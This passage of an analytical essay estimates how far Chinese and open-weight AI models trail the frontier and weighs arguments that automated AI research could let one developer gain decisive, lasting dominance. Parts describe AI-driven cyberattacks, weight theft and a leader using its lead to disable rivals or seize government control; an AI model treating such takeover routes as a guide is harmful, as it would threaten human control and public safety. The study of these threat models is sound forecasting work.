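| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (0.3 points short) | 1.5 months |

The average lag is about two and a half months. Three different companies were the first to catch up, so OpenAI had no single close pursuer, and any one rival could be much further behind. Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 scored about the same as GPT-5.2 Pro, which was four months older. xAI had matched o3 in July 2025, but its Grok 4.3 Beta of April 2026 still scored a point below GPT-5, which was more than eight months older.

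By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 on the index and Anthropic's best model 165. The top score was rising by about 15 points a year, so the two-point gap amounts to roughly seven weeks of progress. The gap is also well within the margin of error. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, and the interval for Fable 5 runs from 158.2 to 169.2. These two models probably share much of that error, since both intervals extend much further above the model's score than below it. The index may therefore rank them more reliably than the overlap suggests, but a two-point difference is still weak evidence that one company is ahead.

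Kokotajlo's retraction implied that as the field sped up, the lag in months would shrink, but not necessarily the gap in ability. These figures allow a rough check. Rivals took a year to match GPT-4 and two to three months to match its successors, while the gap in points fell proportionally less. In July 2023, GPT-4 was about 6 points ahead of Claude 2, then Anthropic's best model. OpenAI was about 3 points ahead of its nearest rival when it released GPT-5, and 5 points ahead when it released GPT-5.5 Pro. These scores are too few and too noisy to confirm his prediction, but they are consistent with it.

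### China and the United States

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score and measured how long ago American models had moved past it, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag never fell below four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

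No Chinese model had passed o3 by the end of 2025, but several have since. On the June 2026 scores, Alibaba passed o1 after 7.2 months, Moonshot passed o3 after 9.4 months, and Zhipu passed GPT-5 after 8.0 months, counting from release to release. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came within a quarter of a point of Gemini 3 Pro after 6.0 months. These lags are about three times as long as those between the leading American companies.

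The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results from its own tests. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the June model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Instead of averaging percentages, CAISI estimates one ability score for each model from the tasks the model solves. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task.

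Some observers concluded that the gap had closed after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, in Arena's general text ranking. Until then, American officials and executives had relied on estimates of a six- to twelve-month gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the accepted figure of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

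Votes reward answers that people like, as GPT-4's followers had already shown, and web pages are easy to like. K3 did less well on the benchmarks Moonshot itself published. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), counted 35 of them. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, and Moonshot had little reason to choose benchmarks that made K3 look bad. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in hacking tests. K3 may well have been only a month or two behind in what ordinary users notice, but that doesn't mean it was that close in general.

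### When the clock starts

Epoch AI's average lags for open-weight models, three months and later four, don't seem to agree with its own measurements in points. In 2026 the gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the pace of recent years, the frontier needs more than four months to move that far:

8 points ÷ 15 points a year ≈ 0.53 years ≈ 6.4 months

The difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model can count as level while probably being somewhat worse. If the open model has to have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months, which fits the 8 points. The October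 2025 estimate has the same mismatch, since it gives a lag of three months but its 7 points would take well over five at this pace.

Studies also measure the lag from different starting dates, which can give different figures for the same model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.4, above GPT-5 Pro and below Gemini 3 Pro. It could be described as 6.4 months behind, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 Pro that much earlier. Epoch AI's method instead counts from the date when closed models first surpassed K2.6's level. Gemini 3 Pro did so in November 2025, which gives a lag of 5.0 months. If the margin of error lets K2.6 count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to surpass it is GPT-5.2 Pro, in December, and the lag is 4.3 months.

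Each of these rules suits a different question. A company deciding whether it can switch to an open model may not care about a difference too small to measure. Someone asking how much warning the world gets before a capability becomes freely available should count from the first closed model that had it, which gives the longest figure. For a project trying to stay ahead, the stricter estimate of six months also seems better, since a rival that wins one redraw in twenty has not really caught up.

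### Hacking skill

Governments have tested open-weight models most closely on hacking, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model or monitor what people do with it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for the models AISI had tested in 2025.

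The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. They range in difficulty from what a technically minded beginner could attempt to what would suit someone with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older.

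The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One simulates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been at the frontier of hacking skill. AISI has only a few such networks and trusts this comparison less. It could not tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track during a long task.

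The followers were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on such a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI warned against projecting the narrower gap forward. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. A later result suggests the warning was sensible. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, trailed closed models by six to seven months. Counting back from the publication date gives mid-March to mid-April, so at best GLM-5.3 had reached the frontier as it stood around the time of the jumps.

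A model half a year behind can still do serious damage. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 per release.

### Public tests and private ones

The main estimates, side by side:

| Source | Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
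| Epoch AI | China and US, general index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and frontier, several fields | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and frontier, several fields | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
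| AISI | Open and closed, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Open and closed, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Open and closed, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months |

The last two rows differ most, although the researchers used the same method for both. They measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score, such as 40%, to when an open model first did. Open models took nearly twice as long to catch up on tests whose questions the developers could not see.

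The usual explanation is *contamination*. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, a model's training data may include them, and the model will then score higher than its ability warrants. A developer can also train on problems similar to the published ones, which is legitimate but has much the same effect. Any company can do this, but followers may have more reason to, because a good benchmark table is the quickest way for a little-known company to attract attention.

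CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 contain a striking example. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacking browser software) | yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
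| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | no | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond and came close to Mythos Preview. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished benchmark, it scored about half as high as Mythos Preview. Zhipu had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

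Contamination cannot explain the whole table, though. GPQA Diamond, which was too hard to separate the models of 2023, is now too easy to separate these. ExploitBench is public, yet GLM-5.2 scored barely half as much as GPT-5.5 on it. ExploitBench and PortBench both require long tasks in which each step depends on the last, and the followers may be further behind at such work, as they were on AISI's simulated networks. Under either explanation, an average over public benchmarks, many of them short and some nearly saturated, makes the gap look smaller than it is.

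The private tests may also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers a model's score. Some of the tests were only partly private, and where leaked questions favoured closed models, those models would have seemed to reach each score earlier than they really did. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, after checking that it could reproduce some of Zhipu's published scores. It still found the large gap on PortBench. This is only one test, but it suggests that faulty hosting is not the main cause of the gap.

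The studies agree more about the size of the gap than about its trend. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's averages also rose slightly, from three months to four, but AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. R1 came out when OpenAI was unusually exposed, so measuring from January 2025 favors the argument that open models have since fallen behind. Most of the evidence is consistent with a lag of six to eight months in mid-2026, but a firm claim that the lag is growing or shrinking would rest on one or two of these studies and ignore the others.

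### Models outsiders could not use

Nearly all of these comparisons count from public releases, so they need correcting for the time each company kept its model to itself:

true lag = lag between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

OpenAI waited 117 days between announcing o3 and releasing it. Google led the index with Gemini 2.5 Pro for the last 22 of those days, but OpenAI probably had a better unreleased model throughout that period. This is uncertain because the released o3 may have been better than the version announced in December. If OpenAI was ahead, one of Google's two leads in the table of companies was a lead only among released models.

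Correcting for unreleased models doesn't always increase the leader's advantage, since followers also hold models back, as DeepSeek did before R1. If all labs wait equally long to release, the true lag equals the public one. Public release dates understate the lag when the leader waits longer than its followers, which is more likely if it has safety or commercial reasons to keep its best model from most customers.

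Anthropic offered Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's June table lists an early version without a score, so the index leaves it out. On 28 May Anthropic released Opus 4.8 to the public. That model scored 61% on PortBench and 38% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had, scored 80% and 57%. CAISI could compare the two because it tested both itself, with their outer layer of safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower the scores.

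Restricting Mythos Preview hid a good deal of Anthropic's lead over Zhipu and DeepSeek, but rather little of its lead over OpenAI, its nearest competitor. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to customers on 23 April, was level with Mythos Preview on PortBench, within the margin of error. It scored somewhat higher on a set of hacking puzzles, 70.5% against 65.6%, and much lower on ExploitBench. A hidden model produces a single leader only if the other leading companies don't have a similar one.

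Epoch AI accepts that its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests and closed companies do not release everything they have. Nobody outside those companies can say how much the unreleased models would change the figure. If a leader held its best model back two months longer than its followers held theirs, a true lag of eight months would appear as six months in public releases.

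### Ten times the compute

Chinese and open-weight developers stayed within six to eight months of the frontier with far less compute. Epoch AI's estimates for single training runs give an idea of the difference:

| Model | Released | ECI | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.1 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.6 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
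| Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.4 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-5 took between 7 and 16 times as much compute as the three Chinese models. These ratios fit the rough estimate that followers have a tenth of the leaders' compute, though the true ratios could be quite different because Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative. *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises the US Congress on China (USCC), attributes the narrow American lead to the advantage in compute.

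DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within half a point of GPT-5 after 8.5 months, using about a seventh of the compute. If better methods alone explained this, the compute needed for a given ability would have to fall about fifteenfold a year. Distillation probably supplied some of the saving. If it cut the compute DeepSeek needed to a third, which is within the several-fold range Epoch AI thought possible, the remaining saving would require a fall of only about threefold a year. That rate is much more plausible, which suggests that a follower with a tenth of the compute depends on borrowing from the leader in some way to stay this close. Tuning towards benchmarks could also account for part of the saving, in which case V4-Pro was not really as good as GPT-5.

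Grok 4 shows that compute alone doesn't produce a lead. On these estimates, xAI used over a hundred times as much compute on it as DeepSeek used on V3.2. Grok 4 scored half a point higher on the index and came out five months earlier. Much of xAI's compute must have gone to things the index doesn't measure, or been wasted.

So a tenfold advantage in compute seems to have given a lead of about half a year over China in this period, and to have mattered less than how well the chips were used. Compute may matter more in other ways, because it also limits how many copies of a model a company can run and how many experiments it can try. If two companies had equally good models and one had ten times the chips, that company could run roughly ten times as many copies, but both would score the same on every benchmark.

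## Arguments from 2025 and 2026 that parity will not last

Many of those who still expect a single winner accept the record of 2022 to 2025 but doubt that it will continue. They think parity will end with *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI with little or no human labour. People did nearly all the research behind the models of 2022 to 2025. A company with more chips could run more copies of its model, but the copies mostly answered customers' questions and did little to speed up work on the next model. With automated research, a lead would speed up the leader's own research, and a lead of a few months could matter far more than it did when OpenAI was ahead with GPT-4 or o1.

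### The dominance doctrine

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements about advanced AI and names one family of views the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the first actor to build AI far beyond human ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think whoever automates AI research first will pull away from everyone else, then use its AI to develop weapons such as drone swarms and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. They think the winner could then shut down every other AI programme by threat or force. Only the claim that the leader will pull away can be compared with the record of AI companies.

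The argument for that claim is that once AI systems do the research, the number and skill of human researchers no longer limit its pace, and better AI does faster research, which produces better AI. If chips or energy become the limit, AI might speed up the design and production of chips too. On this view, any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen, so even a small lead at the right moment is enough to end parity.

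Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because in those months AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Dario Amodei suggested in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek that a temporary lead could become durable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticises the rhetoric of an AI race, also finds it plausible that a leader could at some point secure its advantage indefinitely.

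Anthropic made the boldest version of this argument in a pitch deck for investors, which TechCrunch reported on in 2023. The company claimed that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That had not happened by September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were still almost level and Chinese developers still close behind, but the "subsequent cycles" have hardly begun.

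*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) graded eight predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay and found three on track, one clearly wrong, and the others open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. This matters for parity because a leader's secrets are worth less if anyone can download a model nearly as good a few months later.

### The leads in *AI 2027*

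*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) works out the argument as a detailed scenario. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and had retracted his argument about soft takeoff four years earlier. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months. The best Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

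In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains its models above all to help with AI research. The scenario measures the benefit with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 10 by the middle of that year.

Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the scenario, and more computing power accounts for the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the overall pace is therefore the average of 1 and the multiplier:

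| Progress multiplier | Overall pace | Ground gained in a year on a rival with no such help |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 3 months of ordinary progress |
| 3 | 2 | 1 year |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 years |

Rivals would also have AI help, which makes the last column less alarming. Suppose a rival is six months behind and reaches a multiplier of 3 six months after OpenBrain does. In those six months, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of ordinary progress and the rival makes half a year's worth. The gap grows from six months of ordinary progress to twelve, then stops growing. The rival remains six months behind in calendar time throughout.

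*AI 2027* doesn't need the lag to grow. In its scenario, China is still only a few months behind the United States as superintelligence approaches. The danger is that a lot can happen in those months, and that such a narrow lead pressures the Americans to hurry past warning signs. The strength of the leading lab, OpenBrain, is also partly hidden. By early 2026 several rivals, including the maker of an open-weight model, have matched its best public model, but OpenBrain has been using a better one internally, which it releases in response.

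*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the race was closer than the scenario had predicted, with "more like a 0-2 month lead" among the top American companies. This roughly agrees with the two to three months that OpenAI's rivals took to match its models on the ECI. Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and AI's contribution to research was also behind schedule.

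A shorter lead would matter less at any speed. At 5.5 times the ordinary overall pace, a two-month lead is worth 11 months of ordinary progress, and a six-month lead is worth 33. But the grading is limited evidence about the mechanism, since AI systems in 2025 helped a good deal with coding and not much with the rest of research. The close race may also have been partly luck, in which case one company could get a few months ahead again by chance.

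### Returns to research

A high multiplier does not by itself produce an explosion, because research might speed up tenfold and then slow down as the easy discoveries run out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate which effect is stronger.

Forethought, a research organisation, considered what would happen if the stock of chips never changed. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often object that chip factories take years to build, but AI systems could still improve a model's architecture, training data, learning methods and surrounding tools. A *software intelligence explosion* is accelerating AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI software on existing hardware. A company that automated this research could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump at once. It is harder to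 say whether progress would then keep accelerating.

The answer depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Software counts as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI, or when the AI improves by an equally useful amount. Once AI does the research, better software means more research, so each doubling of software also doubles the effort going into the next one. In the simplest version of the model:

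time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The condition for an explosion is that *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes a little over four and the third takes three, and an endless series of doublings would fit into less than 21 months. If *r* is a half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing.

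Forethought estimated *r* by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months after November 2021, but cheaper chips and thinner profit margins accounted for some of that. Forethought chose six months as a compromise between the two. For image recognition, training compute halved more slowly, about every 16 months. Forethought measured research effort by the number of human researchers, which had probably grown more slowly than software had improved, putting *r* above 1.

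The value may not be far above 1. The same researchers later guessed a central value of 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, the simple formula makes each doubling only 11% quicker than the last, and accounting for duplicated research would reduce the acceleration further. They put the chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. They warned that these numbers depend heavily on guesswork.

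None of this implies a single winner, because several companies could go through a software intelligence explosion a few months apart, just as they developed reasoning models a few months apart. Whether the gap between them grows or shrinks depends on how the rate of progress changes over time.

### What a four-month lag turns into

Suppose a follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, *L* months later, with its own AI systems doing its research. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the distance between them changes even though the time between them stays the same. With a four-month lag, three kinds of growth give very different results.

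The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year on the ECI, so a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points. If it rose ten times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of 50 points, which is more than the 41 points between the original GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, released three and a half years apart.

Points are less informative if the question is how much work each company's AI can do. Suppose that this quantity grows tenfold a year:

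leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 10^(4/12) ≈ 2.2

The ratio stays at 2.2 as long as the growth rate stays the same. So if the gap is measured as a ratio, the dominance doctrine's claim that any gap must widen is wrong for steady exponential growth, even when AI does all the research. But if growth became ten times as fast, the ratio would climb to about 2,150 over four months and then hold steady.

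The claim is right if growth keeps accelerating, as it would with *r* above 1. The simplest curve of this kind is *K*/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date, *T* is the date at which the curve would reach infinity, and *K* sets the scale. The follower is at *K*/(*T* − *t* + *L*), so:

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*)

The table gives both companies' abilities in multiples of the leader's ability a year before *T*.

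| Time before *T* | Leader | Follower, 4 months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 1 week | 52 | 2.8 | 18 |

The follower keeps accelerating but still falls further and further behind in ability, because the leader is always on a steeper part of the curve. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because each doubling on this curve takes half as long as the one before, which is a much sharper acceleration than an *r* of 1.2 implies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports strong disagreement among forecasters about how much the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete should bend upwards, and their forecasts vary enormously as a result.

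No real quantity reaches infinity, and limits on progress would let the follower catch up. Suppose that software cannot improve beyond the level the leader reaches one month before *T*. The leader stops at 12 while the follower is at 2.4. The follower reaches 6 three months later and 12 a month after that. The leader's large advantage therefore lasts four months, the same as the original lag. *AI 2027* includes a similar calculation. If five to ten years of ordinary research would use up the possible improvements, a company working at 100 times the ordinary speed would use them up in 18 to 37 days, before a rival four months behind had started.

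The follower will catch up if the leader spends its four-month lead selling its AI, but may never catch up if the leader uses that time to disable the follower's data centres or take control of a government. The peak size of the lead also matters, since a leader 5 times ahead may not be able to do what a leader 2,000 times ahead could. Forethought's researchers guessed that the limits of software improvement are far off, with room for 6 to 16 more tenfold improvements when AI first automates its own research.

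### Building on the leader's model

The formulas assume that the follower has to develop every generation of AI for itself, which the economist Parker Whitfill doubted. Suppose a company uses its sixth model to build its seventh and its seventh to build its eighth. A fast follower that gets access to the eighth can use it to build a ninth, and would then be in front without having paid to develop the sixth, seventh or eighth.

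This goes beyond distillation, because Whitfill's follower uses the leader's model to do research and can surpass that model. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude for research on model design, which would be close to what Whitfill describes. Whitfill asked how a leader could forbid such use, legally or technically. Contracts are a weak answer, since Anthropic says several companies have already ignored its terms.

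The usual answer is that the leader could keep its best model for its own researchers and offer the public a weaker one, or a narrow one that is useless for AI research. It could also limit each customer's usage, since serious research would take a lot of computing. OpenBrain does something similar, using its new model for months before releasing it.

Withholding also becomes more effective as research speeds up. At ten times the speed, a delay like the seven months before GPT-4's release would equal almost six years of ordinary progress. Even if the leader did not plan to withhold a model, the time a company normally spends testing it and preparing it for sale would keep followers many generations behind.

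Christiano's old objection, that a company that doesn't sell access to its model will run short of money, matters little if the company needs to withhold the model for only six months. It matters more if the explosion takes several years, or if no single company is far ahead. In the second case, a rival can sell access to a similar model and the follower can use that instead, so the leader's secrecy protects it only if the second and third companies withhold their models too.

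A follower can also steal the model. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from taking their models' weights. On a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding the best-equipped states, they place the companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that a few months' work could raise them to level 4. A follower willing to steal could then catch up whenever it liked, provided it had people skilled enough to run and improve the stolen model.

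In *AI 2027*, stealing OpenBrain's model in early 2026 would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%. But China's leaders think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security, so they must decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. Theft closes the gap when it happens, but each side's later speed still depends on its own chips. Theft is also a more realistic option for China than for Anthropic or Google, so it does less to keep American companies level with one another.

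### Chips as a brake and as an advantage

Forethought examined two ways that limited computing power could slow automated research for everyone. First, researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many at once, however many AI researchers there are. Second, training each new generation of model can take months. If a training run takes three months, no company can go through several generations in the last month before *T*, so the steepest part of the curve above cannot happen.

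Forethought saw plausible ways around both obstacles. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper in the past, and a run that needs half the computing takes half the time on the same chips. Each improvement in software could therefore shorten the wait for the next. That seems right for gradual shortening, but it is hard to be confident because nobody has tried to run a laboratory with a hundred times as many researchers as its chips can keep busy.

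If these bottlenecks are severe, progress speeds up less and a four-month lag stays closer to 5 points than to 50. But followers may not benefit, because the company with the largest supply of whatever most limits research has an advantage. Researchers at Forethought give central guesses that ten times as many AI researchers working in parallel would only double the pace of software progress, and that adding ten times the chips for experiments would make it about four times as fast.

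Those figures matter for Chinese developers, who have so far stayed close to the American leaders with far less computing power. With automated research, they would progress more slowly than the leader instead of following a few months behind at the same pace. Even at half the leader's pace, a follower needs two months to match one month of the leader's progress, so its lag grows by a month for every month the leader advances. The three leading American companies have more similar chip supplies, so the same argument gives much less reason to expect one of them to leave the other two behind.

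### An edge over slightly older AI

Even a leader that pulls ahead may not be able to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the leader's opponents will have AI only slightly worse than its own. They say people who expect dominance often make the wrong comparison, imagining very advanced AI easily defeating a world equipped with today's AI.

They argue that believers in a race seem to assume some capability level *N* at which AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone at level *N* − 1. They consider it at least as likely that no single step is enough, and that a leader at level 30 could dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. This resembles Christiano's 2018 argument.

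Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons, such as drones, and that progress in robotics has been fairly slow. A leader with better designs would still have to build the weapons, and if that took two years, a follower four months behind in software would have time to catch up before the leader could use its advantage. The argument applies less well to cyberattacks, which need no factories, or to persuading and bribing the right people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect that a state that feared being dominated would consider sabotage or missile strikes on data centres, which would slow the leader without helping the follower advance.

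Their comparison is a good correction, but how much it helps depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that one level is 5 points on the ECI. At the recent pace, a follower six months behind trails by one and a half levels. At ten times that pace, it trails by 15 levels, the same gap as in their example of a leader who could dominate. "Slightly older" AI can therefore be much worse. They recognise this and call it an open question whether anyone could establish such a large lead. They cite diminishing returns and distillation as reasons for doubt, and self-improving algorithms as a reason to think it possible.

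### Gaps that widen without automated research

All the arguments so far rely on AI speeding up AI research. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) asked whether a lead could also become permanent through ordinary economic growth. He defined a *decisive economic advantage* as an early lead that reinforces itself, widening the income gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance. His model represents two economic blocs, such as the United States and China, rather than companies.

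The model follows the gap between the blocs in the quality of their AI and in how widely they use it. Both are differences of logarithms, so a constant gap means a constant ratio. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as chips are plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in quality gap = *λₓ* × quality gap + *β* × use gap

change in use gap = *λ*_z × use gap + *ρ* × quality gap

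The two *λ*s are normally negative, because rivals copy good ideas and markets fill up, and both processes shrink a lead. The other two terms enlarge it. A bloc that uses more AI learns more about how to improve it (*β*), and a bloc with better AI finds more uses for it (*ρ*). With both *λ*s negative, the lead grows if

*β* × *ρ* > *λₓ* × *λ*_z

In one of Sytsma's examples, both *λ*s are −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year if nothing else happened. Both *β* and *ρ* are 0.9. The left side is therefore 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead grows, in what Sytsma calls a flywheel. A leader that starts 10% ahead in both quality and use is about 21% ahead after a year and has nearly five times its rival's level of both after four, provided it does not run out of chips.

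A chip shortage would hold the leader back at first. But a richer bloc can spend more on chips and data centres, run more AI on them, learn more from running it, and become richer still. If it reinvests enough of its income, the shortage stops protecting the follower and starts holding it back, because the follower is too poor to buy enough chips.

Automated research enters the model as a positive *λₓ*, which means that a lead in quality makes itself grow. Sytsma allowed values up to 0.5 and based that limit partly on Forethought's work:

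0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

Here software currently grows at a rate of 1.4 a year, automation quadruples that rate, and half of software progress counts towards quality. The 0.25, which Sytsma assumed for simplicity, is the share of the extra speed that the leader keeps after everyone else has copied what they can. If that share were 0.05, the result would be about 0.1. Kokotajlo's retraction depended on the same unknown share, which the model cannot determine.

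Because many of the numbers are uncertain, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs tended back towards equality. In 2,024 runs, about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead grew slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew *λₓ* evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five runs in eight included automated research from the start. Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included it. Of the other 82, 80 reached that gap through reinvestment in chips and 2 through the flywheel alone. About 1,500 runs must have lacked automated research, so roughly one in 18 of those ended in extreme dominance. Sytsma is right that a lead can become decisive without an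 intelligence explosion, but in his simulations it seldom becomes extreme without one.

The record of 2022 to 2025 shows little sign of the flywheel either, at least between companies. OpenAI had by far the best-known chatbot and presumably learned a good deal from its users, yet rivals kept matching its systems within a few months. This is weak evidence against the model, which assumes AI that can do any job a person can. The chatbots of those years could not do that, so using them more widely did not make one country or company vastly richer than another.

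Leads that build up through the economy would also grow more slowly and be easier to reverse. Runs with automated research took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, and the others took longer. Sytsma then let the follower restrict the leader's chip supply and the speed of its data centre expansion once the leader was five times richer. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, medium-strength restrictions prevented it in about two-thirds of those without automated research but only 6% of those with it.

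## What the automation of AI research had done to the gaps by late 2026

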